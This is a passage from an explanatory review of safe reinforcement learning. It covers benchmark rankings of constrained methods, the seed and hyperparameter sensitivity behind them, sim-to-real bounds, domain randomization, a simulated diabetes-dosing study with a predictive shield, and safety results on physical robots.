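Several wins depend on tiny differences in cost. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS got more reward than PPOLag but lost because its cost was 25.1, just over the limit of 25, while PPOLag's was 24.9. CRPO lost two combinations in the same way, with costs of 25.0 and 25.3. Raising the limit by 2% would put CRPO level with FOCOPS without any change to the policies. A method that uses all the cost it is allowed ends up at about 25, so whether it passes depends largely on chance.

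PPO's two wins have a different cause. On three of the 24 combinations, PPO stays under the limit of 25 without being trained to, so the constraint has no effect and the results reflect only how well each method learns the task.

The ranking of methods also depends on whether violations during training count. P3O has the most wins, but on five of the eight easiest tasks it exceeded the limit during training by more than PPOLag, PPOPID or FOCOPS did. On the Humanoid running task, its average excess during training was larger than the limit itself.

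The ranking of methods also changes from one suite to another. PPOPID, the favorite on HASARD, wins only one combination on CRAX. P3O leads on CRAX, but its cost on the easiest level of HASARD's Precipice Plunge was 176, against a limit of 50. The two suites have the same lead author and training length, so the disagreement probably comes more from their tasks and settings than from their general approach to testing.

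### Seeds and settings

To find out how many seeds a fair comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They then calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score for smaller numbers of seeds. The interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. A method that averages a reward of 30 over three seeds could therefore have a true average of 20 or 40, and many published differences between methods are smaller than that.

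Further seeds help less, and some tasks remain noisy. Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway still had intervals of about 30% with ten seeds, because training sometimes fails to produce a useful policy. With few seeds, the interval can also be misleadingly narrow. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

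More seeds can't correct for a bad choice of settings. In PPO-based methods, a parameter called the clip limits how far a training update can usefully change the probability of an action. The main CRAX results used a clip of 0.3. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it to 0.1 on Point Push, PPOLag's reward rose from 25 to 81, PPOPID's from 31 to 81 and P3O's from 34 to 82. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, had earned 50, so changing a setting that isn't specific to safety moved PPOLag from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead. This test had only three seeds, on a task where three seeds had already given misleading results, but all three methods improved, and a clip of 0.2 gave rewards in between.

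Tuning FOCOPS would narrow the gap, since it reached 71 with a different value for one of its own parameters and longer training. Giving every method the same value of a shared parameter doesn't make the comparison fair either, because a researcher could still determine the winner by choosing that value. For example, many learning methods include a bonus for random behavior to encourage exploration. With no bonus, FOCOPS earned 54 on Point Push and PPOLag earned 5. With four times the default bonus, FOCOPS earned 29 and PPOLag earned 70.

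The underlying learner also affects the results. Tomilin and colleagues combined the same Lagrangian idea with SAC, which reuses old experience, and tested it on a task in which a humanoid has to move forward while crouching. This version earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPOLag, and both met the limit.

The choice of settings affected cost far less than reward. In nearly all the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried on Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit. These methods keep adjusting how heavily they penalize cost until it reaches the limit, which compensates for many poor settings. They have no similar mechanism to correct a low reward.

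### The case of Constrained Policy Optimization

Such a ranking can stay unsettled for years, as it did for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO has stronger theory than a simple Lagrangian method, and it enforced constraints better in the original 2017 paper. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including CPO's lead author, Joshua Achiam, found that the Lagrangian approach enforced them better on Safety Gym.

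"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measured how far each method's final cost exceeded the limit, relative to PPO's excess, and averaged the result over 18 environments. CPO's excess was 59% of PPO's, compared with 2% for the Lagrangian version of TRPO and 3% for the Lagrangian version of PPO. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but under the paper's ranking rule, higher reward cannot make up for breaking the limit.

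Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and suggested that the new environments were harder than those in the original paper. Other possible reasons are that they left out a component of the original method that predicted failures, tuned the settings by hand and used three seeds.

Later results support part of the reversal. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from three separate code libraries on four navigation tasks. CPO exceeded the cost limit in all 12 cases, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in four of 12. But how far CPO exceeded the limit depended heavily on the implementation. On the Point robot's Goal task, its cost was 1.10 times the limit in one library, 1.99 times in another and 2.05 times in the third. The implementation can matter even more for other methods. On the Car robot's Button task, the cost of FOCOPS was 1.21 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' library and 6.02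 times in the original implementation.

A broader comparison by Ji and colleagues, on 26 tasks, weakens the case against CPO. CPO met the limit on 14 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian on 12 and PPO-Lagrangian on 19. On the six running tasks, CPO was the only one of the three that always met it. PPO-Lagrangian's lead comes from the 20 navigation tasks, where it met the limit 14 times and the other two met it eight times each. But in six of those 14 cases, it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward, which suggests that it was safe largely because it achieved little. If such cases are excluded for all three methods, the navigation totals are eight for PPO-Lagrangian, eight for TRPO-Lagrangian and seven for CPO.

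CRAX and HASARD can't settle whether simple Lagrangian methods are better than CPO, because neither comparison includes CPO. CPO's stronger theory has clearly not made it safer in practice, but the evidence that the Lagrangian methods are better in general is weaker than the Safety Gym result suggested.

Newer comparisons also disagree about the same method. Hazra and colleagues report that FOCOPS struggled to find a policy within the cost limit on the Ant and HalfCheetah running tasks. In Ji and colleagues' results, its costs were 60% of the same limit on Ant and 12% on HalfCheetah.

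### Which comparisons hold up

The suites reliably separate methods that constrain cost from those that ignore it. PPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks in Ji and colleagues' comparison, by factors from 1.3 to 38. It also exceeded the limit in 21 of the 24 combinations on CRAX. On most of these tasks, the gap is too large for any plausible change of seed or settings to close.

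The benchmarks can also show whether a method keeps its average cost near a chosen limit. PPOLag did so on both CRAX and HASARD. On HASARD it sometimes went over the limit, but by less than 15% in 17 of 18 combinations of task and level. PPOSauté was over the limit in most combinations on CRAX and on five of the six easiest HASARD tasks. On Point Goal and Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues found no setting that gave it both an acceptable cost and a good reward.

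The suites don't support a general ranking of the constrained methods by reward. Differences of 10% or 20% are within the noise of most published experiments, and even a threefold difference can disappear with one change of settings. A claim that a new method is the best deserves little weight if its inventors tuned it carefully and ran the older methods with default settings, or copied the older scores from a paper that used different code.

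A team choosing a method would learn more by tuning two or three candidates with equal effort on a simulator of its own machine. Fast simulation makes this practical. The full CRAX comparison, with hundreds of training runs, took two weeks on a single graphics processor.

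## Why can a policy that is safe in simulation be unsafe elsewhere?

A team can tune a few methods on a simulator of its own machine and get a policy that is safe there, but the real machine will behave differently. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual differences. Sensors give wrong or partial readings, motors are noisy or fail, physical properties differ from their modeled values, and other drivers do things that nobody simulated. Some of these differences hardly matter, but others make a policy that had zero safety cost in simulation violate its constraints constantly.

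### How a small error adds up

The simulation lemma, a standard result, gives an upper bound on the difference between a policy's cost on the real machine and its cost in the simulator. The costs are discounted, meaning the cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If no step costs more than c_max, the discounted total can't exceed c_max/(1 − γ).

The lemma measures the simulator's error by the total variation distance ε, which is the most that any event's probability at the next step differs between the simulator and the real machine. With ε = 0.01, if the robot has a 3% chance of slipping at the next step in the simulator, the real chance is between 2% and 4%.

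Let V_sim(s) and V_real(s) be the policy's discounted cost from state s in the two systems, and let Δ be the largest gap between them in any state. The immediate cost is the same in both, so the gap comes entirely from the next state s′:

V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ (E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)]) + γ E_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)]

The first term is the effect of one wrong step. The simulator misplaces at most a share ε of the probability, and landing in the wrong state changes the future cost by at most c_max/(1 − γ). The second term is the effect of all later errors, which is at most γΔ. Therefore

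Δ ≤ γ ε c_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γ ε c_max/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the added discounted cost is 99. The usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 averages 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted budget of 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5. An error of one percentage point per step could therefore add about 40 times the budget. However, the bound is barely informative, because the discounted cost can't exceed 100 in any case.

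Some of this pessimism comes from the derivation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They track instead how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t, or 37% after 100 steps in this example. When the simulator's cost function is exact, their bound is

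Δ ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) − c_max/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This bound is 49.7, still 20 times the budget, and no general bound can be lower because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. Translated into costs, their example is a robot that always stays in a safe state in the simulator. On the real machine, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state it can never leave, which costs 1 per step. Over 1,000 steps, its undiscounted cost is zero in simulation and about 900 in reality.

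### Why the real gap is usually smaller

The robot in this example can't recover from a fall. If it could get up after one unsafe step, the same 1% error would add only about 10 unsafe steps per 1,000. If getting up took three steps, the error would add about 29, which is over the usual limit. A policy that responds to what it observes can often correct small errors before they grow, but a drone that has hit a wall usually can't recover.

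The lemma also uses the simulator's largest error in any state, even one the policy never visits. For example, badly simulated stairs don't affect a robot that stays on one floor. *SPiDR* instead derives a bound that averages the error over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in simulation.

That bound also measures error as a distance. Total variation treats a robot that ends up a millimeter from its predicted position the same as one that ends up a meter away. For a simulator and a machine without any randomness, ε is 1 as soon as the two positions differ at all. The bound in *SPiDR* is roughly

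real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between the simulated and real next states

Here L is the most that one unit of displacement can add to the future cost on the real machine. Suppose the average error is one millimeter per step and L is 0.01 per millimeter. With γ = 0.99, the extra cost is at most 0.99. A policy that used its whole discounted budget of 2.5 in simulation would have a real cost of at most 3.5, or about 35 unsafe steps per 1,000. But nobody knows the average error or L before collecting data on the real machine, and L is large wherever a small displacement has serious consequences, such as at the top of a staircase.

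Training favors policies with high reward and low measured safety cost, so it tends to select behavior whose safety cost the simulator underestimates. The simulator's error may therefore be larger in the states the policy visits than it is on average.

### The optimizer leaves no margin

A policy that uses its whole cost limit in simulation will exceed the limit if its cost rises at all elsewhere. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that an optimal policy uses the whole limit whenever exceeding it would earn more reward. The proof allows the controller to switch between policies, so a policy that stayed below the limit could be improved by occasionally switching to one that breaks the limit for more reward, while keeping the average cost within the limit.

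In Ji and colleagues' results for the Point robot's Goal task, a Lagrangian method earned a reward of 19.0 at a cost of 22.9, and unconstrained PPO earned 26.3 at a cost of 48.2. Suppose a controller used PPO's policy in a random 8% of episodes and the Lagrangian policy in the rest. Its average reward would rise to 19.6 and its average cost to 24.9, within the limit of 25. A perfect optimizer would always accept more cost for more reward up to the limit. If every cost were then 10% higher on the real machine, the controller would exceed the limit.

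Trained policies are not perfectly optimal, and some happen to stay well below the cost limit. A team can create this margin deliberately by training with a lower limit. Using a limit of 12.5 instead of 25 in simulation would allow the cost to double before it reached 25, but the policy would usually earn less reward.

### Safe on average across simulators

The usual way to prepare a policy for an uncertain machine is domain randomization, which trains it in many simulators with different masses, friction and other properties. With a cost limit, the requirement becomes

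E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d

where ξ stands for one set of physical properties and C_ξ(π) is the policy's cost in that simulator. This limits the average over the simulators, but the operator has only one machine. Suppose the policy has a cost of 10 in nine simulators and 160 in the tenth, which has the most slippery floor. The average is 25, so the policy passes, but on a floor like the tenth its cost is more than six times the limit.

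Domain randomization trains a policy across a range of simulators, but it can underestimate the real cost because averaging can hide high costs in a few simulators and because the real machine may lie outside the range. *SPiDR* cites both problems and adds a penalty to the cost where the simulators disagree about what happens next. A team could instead require the policy to meet the cost limit in every simulator, or in the worst 5% of them. This would protect against a hazard that some simulators include, such as a slippery floor, but not against a machine unlike any of them. A wide enough range may also leave no policy that is both safe and useful.

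### Wrong and late readings

A policy can also fail on a perfectly simulated machine if its sensors are wrong. Liu and colleagues model this by changing what the policy observes while leaving the true state alone. If a wrong reading affects only one step, the extra discounted cost is at most

2Lη c_max (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here η is the size of the sensor error, L is how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations, and p is the highest probability that any action leads straight into an unsafe state. If the error shifts the action probabilities by at most 0.01, and γ and c_max are as before, one wrong reading can add up to about 2 to the discounted cost, which is most of the budget of 2.5. For errors throughout an episode, the bound in the same example is about 980, but the true maximum is 100, so the bound is not a useful estimate. Both bounds suggest that a policy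 should react smoothly to its observations and keep its distance from hazards.

Liu and colleagues also searched for the sensor errors that do the most harm. One of their attacks changes the readings so that the policy earns as much reward as possible. This can make the policy unsafe, because the best safe policy already earns the most reward possible within the safety limit, and any policy that earns more must exceed that limit. An operator who monitored only productivity would see no warning. In their experiments, this attack was highly effective at causing unsafe behavior, and training on attacked observations made policies more resistant. Ordinary sensor noise is less dangerous than an attack because nobody chooses it to do harm.

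Delay causes errors that grow with speed. If a robot drives at two meters per second and its position data is a tenth of a second old, the robot is 20 centimeters from the position its policy uses. A policy that learned in simulation to pass ten centimeters from a hazard would drive the robot into it.

Blood glucose sensors have a similar lag because they measure glucose under the skin, where the level changes later than in the blood. If the lag is ten minutes and a patient's glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) each minute, the sensor shows 80 when the true value is 60. The reading is in the safe range even though the patient is already below the usual lower limit of 70.

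### Costs that nobody can measure, or nobody wrote down

A simulator can calculate the cost from exact information that real sensors don't provide. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses simulated diabetes patients and bases the cost on their true blood glucose, while the policy receives only a noisy, delayed sensor reading. A doctor using the policy would have to estimate the cost from the sensor. Similarly, if a warehouse robot's training cost came from the exact distance to every object, its operator may not know after deployment whether the policy still meets the cost limit. A Lagrangian method that kept learning on the real robot would have no reliable cost for adjusting its penalty.

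Other hazards are missing from the cost function. A policy with zero cost on the first level of Safety Gym's Goal task, where hitting the vase adds no cost, could still break things in a warehouse, even if the simulator's physics were perfect. The simulation lemma doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the cost function describes the harm correctly in both systems. More simulated tests with the same cost function can't reveal the problem either, so a person has to notice the missing hazard and add it to the function.

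### Familiar physics, unfamiliar situations

A policy can also fail in a new situation even when the simulator's physics and cost function are correct. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested this in small grids with one goal and one square of lava. They trained agents on a fixed number of layouts and tested them on new ones, counting each step into lava as a catastrophe. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, agents using DQN, a standard learning method, walked into lava on some new ones. Some methods performed perfectly in training but failed on new layouts.

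Two additions reduced these failures. One was an ensemble, which averages the action ratings of nine separately trained agents so that one agent's mistake matters less. The other was a blocker, a separate network that learns which actions lead straight into lava and rejects them. The blocker was sometimes too cautious. With more than 100 training layouts, agents that used it reached the goal less often than plain DQN agents.

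Ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. In the grid, the agent enters the lava one step after the fatal move, but in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after a jump it can't undo. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay explains the difference in results. The delay would also limit any safety check that looks only one step ahead.

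These agents were simple by later standards, and the newer suites randomize their layouts, which guards against this kind of failure. But a policy can become just as dependent on the robot's mass, motors and sensors, which stay fixed.

### A heavier robot on a slippery floor

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Point robots to move around three Safety-Gymnasium scenes without exceeding a cost limit. They then tested each robot under 64 combinations of mass and friction, using eight values of each, from 50% to 150% of the original.

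They also trained robots with random noise added to their actions, to stand in for unfamiliar physics. The table compares a robot trained without noise to one whose actions during training were 29% noise. Each cell shows the average cost over the 64 combinations, followed by the worst.

| Scene | Cost limit | No noise: average, worst | With noise: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 317, 805 | 0.1, 3.2 |
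| 5 hazards | 8 | 269, 863 | 18, 96 |
| 8 hazards and 8 vases | 25 | 89, 537 | 168, 859 |

In the second and third scenes, the positions of the objects change between rounds of training.

When the robots trained without noise, their average cost was over the limit in all three scenes, by a factor of 63 in the simplest one. Training with noise solved the problem in that scene, helped a great deal in the second and made things worse in the third. These results show that a robot can meet its limit under one set of physics and far exceed it under another, but they can't show how much noise is best, because Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of robots for each amount. The hardest combination appeared to be high mass with low friction, which makes a robot slow to stop or turn.

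Zubia and colleagues prove that if a policy is safe under all physics within a certain distance of the simulator's, it is safe in any new system whose physics are within that distance. An operator who doesn't know the real physics can't check whether they are. A link between the amount of noise and the distance it covers has been proven only in special cases.

### New patients

The study by Kwon and colleagues, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests eight constrained methods for loss of safety. Its simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of fast-acting insulin and a meal. Fixed rules block insulin when the glucose sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and limit how often the patient eats or injects.

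For each of the nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one simulated patient for 5 million steps, with three seeds per method. They then tested it without further training on the group's nine other patients for seven simulated days. The patients differ in properties the policy can't observe, such as how strongly they respond to insulin.

The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, gives extra weight to low glucose, which is more dangerous in the short term. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

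The table shows the time in range on the training patient and on the unseen patients, averaged over all groups. The last three columns show how many percentage points a shield, described below, added for each type of diabetes.

| Method | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
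| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPOLag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPOLag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the unseen patients. Their time in the safe glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The study's separate results for each type of diabetes imply slightly smaller drops, of about 6 to 13 points.

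PCPO, which takes a step toward higher reward and then projects the policy back toward the cost limit, is the exception. Its time in range rose by 2 points, but only because it had never learned to control glucose, keeping even its training patient in range just 37% of the time.

Training on one patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients is scarce, but a developer with a simulator could train on many virtual patients, which would probably make the drop smaller. However, all the patients were simulated and came from the same family of models. Real patients also fall ill, forget meals and misjudge portions, so they may differ from a training patient in more ways than the virtual ones did.

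### What the shield recovered

A shield is a separate component that checks actions while the policy is running. This study's shield uses a neural network to predict a patient's glucose over the next two hours, adjusting its predictions to the patient's recent history. It makes a prediction for each of the policy's most likely insulin doses combined with every possible meal size. If glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL or rise too close to 180, the shield makes that action less likely. If glucose is already below 60, it recommends fast carbohydrates and blocks insulin.

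The shield helped most methods, and in some cases it made up for the whole loss. With it, CPO reached a time in range of 95% on type 2 patients with a pump. Of the 24 combinations of method and diabetes type, 14 met both targets with the shield and 2 met them without it.

The shield did little for PCPO because the shield chooses among actions the policy generates, and PCPO's were poor. It also slightly reduced time in range for type 1 patients under CUP. For type 2 patients without a pump, it made glucose more variable under PPOLag, RCPO and TRPOLag, even though patients spent more time in range under all three. Kwon and colleagues attribute the added variability to the rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly. They consider it an acceptable trade-off for avoiding dangerous lows, but high variability has its own medical risks, and the cost function has no separate term for it.

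A simpler shield with fixed rules often did more harm than good. For type 1 patients under PPOLag, it reduced low-glucose episodes but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2% to 14% and lowered time in range from 79% to 73%. The rules forced large insulin doses when glucose was high, which could push glucose too low. They then called for food, which raised it again. A safety rule that seems sensible at each moment can therefore destabilize the system over several hours.

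The predictive shield's safety proof depends on accurate predictions. An action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with high probability if the network rarely overestimates glucose by more than the 10 mg/dL safety margin. In one test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, which is too large for the margin to cover reliably. The policy can also still choose an action that failed the check, because the shield only makes such actions less likely.

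In the main tests, simulated patients followed every recommendation that the fixed rules allowed. When they followed only half of these recommendations, the shield still added 2 to 5 points of time in range for every method. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Kwon and colleagues tried four strengths of the shield and reported the best for each method.

Predicting so many outcomes also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower, which may be acceptable for a decision every five minutes but would be a serious obstacle for a robot that acts many times a second. The shield's network learned from the same simulator that produced the test patients. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make its predictions wrong, and the shield could then approve a dose that the patient can't tolerate.

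## What happens when these policies run on physical robots?

The unseen diabetes patients and the heavy robots on slippery floors were all simulated. Two recent studies measured the safety of constrained policies in simulation and then on physical robots. *SPiDR* reports results for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot, in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. Every policy was trained only in simulation.

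| Robot | Training method | Counted as unsafe | Real trials | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | Domain randomization | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the arena | 5 per policy | Within the limit | Over the limit, at 6.2 times SPiDR's cost |
| Race car | SPiDR | Same | 5 per policy | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Go1 | Domain randomization | A joint near the end of its range | 10 per policy | Within the limit | Over the limit, at 26.1 times SPiDR's cost |
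| Go1 | SPiDR | Same | 10 per policy | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Jackal | Limit on the worst 10% of episodes | Collision | 500 in total | 1.7% of runs | 8.0% of runs |

The simulated results alone gave no reason to hold back any of the five. On the hardware, both sets of policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded their limits, and the Jackal crashed almost five times as often as it did in simulation.

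### Adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR, the method that gives the paper its name, trains across many varied simulators, as ordinary domain randomization does, and changes only the cost that the learner receives. At each step of a simulated episode, the program does the following:

1. The policy observes the state s and chooses an action a. One simulator, with its own mass, friction and so on, calculates the next state, the reward and the ordinary cost c.
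2. The program gives the same s and a to n other simulators with different physical properties and collects their predictions of the next state.
3. It calculates how much the predictions vary in each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds up the variances: v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s_1j, …, s_nj), where s_ij is component j of simulator i's prediction.
4. It records the cost as c + w·v(s, a), where w is a fixed weight.
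5. The episode continues from the next state that the first simulator calculated.

Any constrained learning method can then train on the recorded costs with the original limit. If a car drives slowly in a straight line, all the simulators put it in nearly the same place, so the penalty is close to zero. In a fast turn, the simulators' small differences in physics put it in different places, so the penalty rises. With a weight of 45, which worked on the race car, a total variance of 0.01 adds 0.45 to the cost of that step. The policy can still take such turns, but they use up some of its cost limit even if the simulated car hits nothing.

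On three simulated walking and running tasks, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the safety cost within its limit in a deliberately altered simulator, which stood in for the real world. Using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

The safety proof builds on the model-error bound described earlier. A policy is safe on the real machine if the penalty is at least as large as the bound's error term. That term is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR substitutes the disagreement between simulators. *SPiDR* proves that, with high probability,

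worst simulator error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where the C's are constants, apart from slowly growing factors of n. The number ε limits how far the real machine may lie from the mixture of simulators. More simulators shrink the last two terms but leave ε alone. Suppose every simulator ignores the slack in a car's steering. The simulators will agree with one another and all be wrong, so the disagreement won't reveal the error. The weight w can be large enough to cover it anyway, but choosing that weight takes some knowledge of how wrong the simulators are.

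### The race car

The car drives to a fixed goal past three obstacles, which the project page for *SPiDR* identifies as tires. Its cost at each step is

c_t = Σ_i 1[the car is within obstacle i] · E_t + 1[the car is outside the arena]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E_t is the car's kinetic energy. Driving into a tire twice as fast therefore costs four times as much. This is closer to real damage than Safety Gym's cost of 1 for any contact, though a total no longer shows whether the car had one hard crash or several soft ones.

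The training simulator uses a simplified car model that leaves out the forces between the tires and the ground. A real car goes roughly where its wheels point at low speed but can slide at high speed. Domain randomization varied properties such as how strongly the car responds to the throttle, but no throttle setting can make the simulated car slide without tire forces in the model.

On the real car, the policies trained with domain randomization broke the limit they had satisfied in simulation. They also earned less reward than SPiDR's policies because they often overshot the goal. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly and stopped in time. Driving too fast reduced both safety and reward here, so the more cautious policies also performed better.

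SPiDR worked even though all its simulators left out the tire forces. This is likely because the simulators disagree most at high speed, where the missing forces also matter most, so the penalty for disagreement discouraged high speeds even though it didn't measure the error from the missing forces. The penalty would not help with a flaw unrelated to anything the simulators vary, such as a weak battery connection.

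The team also tried adding a safety margin by training the car's policies with lower cost limits of 7.5 and zero. The cost on the real car fell, but both versions still exceeded the original limit. With a limit of zero, training never produced a policy that met the constraint, even in simulation. Lowering the limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including on slow, straight stretches where the simulator is accurate.

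Policies trained with domain randomization still broke the limit when the team widened the randomized throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. This test used a more realistic simulator in place of the real car.

### How much the weight depends on the real robot

*SPiDR* describes its transfer as "zero-shot", meaning that the policy is safe on the real machine without having learned from it. This is true of the policy, but the weight w is partly tuned on the real robot. The recommended procedure is to estimate the size of the disagreement in simulation and use it to find a range of weights that make the penalty about as large as the cost. The team then tests the largest of these weights on the real robot and lowers it until the real cost comes close to the limit.

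Starting with a large weight makes sense because it makes the first runs the most cautious. Both robots met their limits from the first deployment when the initial weight was large enough. But the later steps deliberately use up the safety margin based on a few runs. If those runs also supply the published cost, it will look somewhat better than it would in fresh trials, because the team stopped at a weight that happened to pass.

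Other methods gather more information before release. According to *SPiDR*, SafeAPT (2022) uses data from the real robot to choose among policies trained in simulation, and Sim-to-Lab-to-Real (2023) adds further training in a more accurate simulator. Both have been validated on real robots. An operator who can do cautious trial runs or use a better simulator has less need to rely on disagreement alone.

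### The robot dog

The Go1's task was to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. Each time step had a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, and 0 otherwise. Large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall. The team chose this constraint partly because the robot measures its joint angles accurately, so the cost measures the same thing on the hardware as in the simulator. Robots can't measure the quantities behind many other constraints, such as distance from a person, as accurately.

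Each policy received the same sequences of commands. Domain randomization failed worse on this robot than on the other, with 26.1 times SPiDR's cost, but its policies lost about as much reward as SPiDR's when moved from simulation to the real robot. An operator who tracked only how well the robots followed commands would have missed the difference in cost. When the team replaced the underlying learning algorithm, SAC, with PPO, SPiDR again met the cost limit on the robot, while domain randomization met it only in simulation.

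They also tested RAMU, an earlier method that trains in a single simulator and guards against model error by using pessimistic estimates of future rewards and costs. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. The comparison is uneven because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomization, and they say that combining RAMU with domain randomization might improve transfer. Still, the result shows that a method designed for robustness can fail on hardware at a task as basic as staying upright.

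### What constraints on legged robots protect

The Go1's cost function protects the robot. A policy could stay within the cost limit and still walk into a child, because neither the cost function nor the task includes people.

*SPiDR* discusses two earlier papers on constrained training for legged robots, *Not only rewards but also constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluation of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms for legged locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023). Both combine constraints with domain randomization, but they use the constraints mainly to shape the style of the robot's gait. According to *SPiDR*, both assess their constraints in simulation and evaluate the results mostly qualitatively. *SPiDR* presents a competing method, so its description may not be neutral. A more natural gait can also reduce wear and falls. Still, a video of a robot walking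 well after constrained training doesn't show how often it exceeded its limits, as the Go1 trials demonstrate.

Constraints of this kind are useful to engineers because they replace hand-tuned penalties with limits in physical units, such as joint limits, which a manufacturer can specify. But an operator who reads that a robot was "trained with safety constraints" still needs to know what each constraint measures, because a robot that stays within its joint limits may need repairs less often without being any safer for people near it.

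### Five hundred runs of the Jackal

The Jackal study has far more real trials than *SPiDR*. In it, He and colleagues trained their policies in a simulated arena, 10 meters square, with eight cylindrical obstacles, four in random positions. The policy received 20 lidar distance readings, the distance and direction to the goal, and its previous commands, and it output a forward speed and a turning speed. A run ended when the robot reached the goal, collided or used up 300 steps.

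Each step within half a meter of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and the constraint limited the conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. In simulation, the method reached the goal in 98.3% of runs, more often than any of the six alternatives.

He and colleagues arranged the laboratory like the simulated arena, so the policy faced familiar obstacles at familiar distances. But the simulated robot was a TurtleBot3, and the real one was a Jackal, which is much heavier. The trials therefore tested the policy with new physics, sensors and delays, but not in a new setting such as a cluttered warehouse with moving people.

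On the Jackal, success fell to 90.0% and collisions rose to 8.0%, or about 40 of the 500 runs. At the simulated rate, there would have been eight or nine collisions. The remaining 2% of runs neither collided nor reached the goal. He et al. attribute the drop in success to factors such as sensor noise and actuation delays.

The size of the increase is less certain than the real collision rate. The simulated rate comes from ten fixed pairs of start and goal for each of five training runs, and it varied between runs by more than its own average, so the true simulated rate could be a few percentage points higher than 1.7%. The real rate comes from 500 trials on the Jackal, and if those trials were independent, the true rate is probably between 6% and 11%.

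### A safety rate that ignores most crashes

He and colleagues also report an overall "safety rate", which was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the Jackal. They conclude that the policy "maintains verified safety margins even under real-world perturbations". The way they calculate the rate explains why it did not fall even though collisions rose.

The safety rate is the share of moments in a recorded run that pass a check for whether small sensor errors could have led to a collision right afterward. For each moment, a program computes the range of speeds the policy could choose if every sensor reading were off by up to 0.01. It picks nine combinations from this range: the lowest, middle and highest forward speed, each with the lowest, middle and highest turning speed. A simple model of the robot's motion then predicts the path for each combination until the next command. The moment passes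 if all nine paths stay clear of obstacles.

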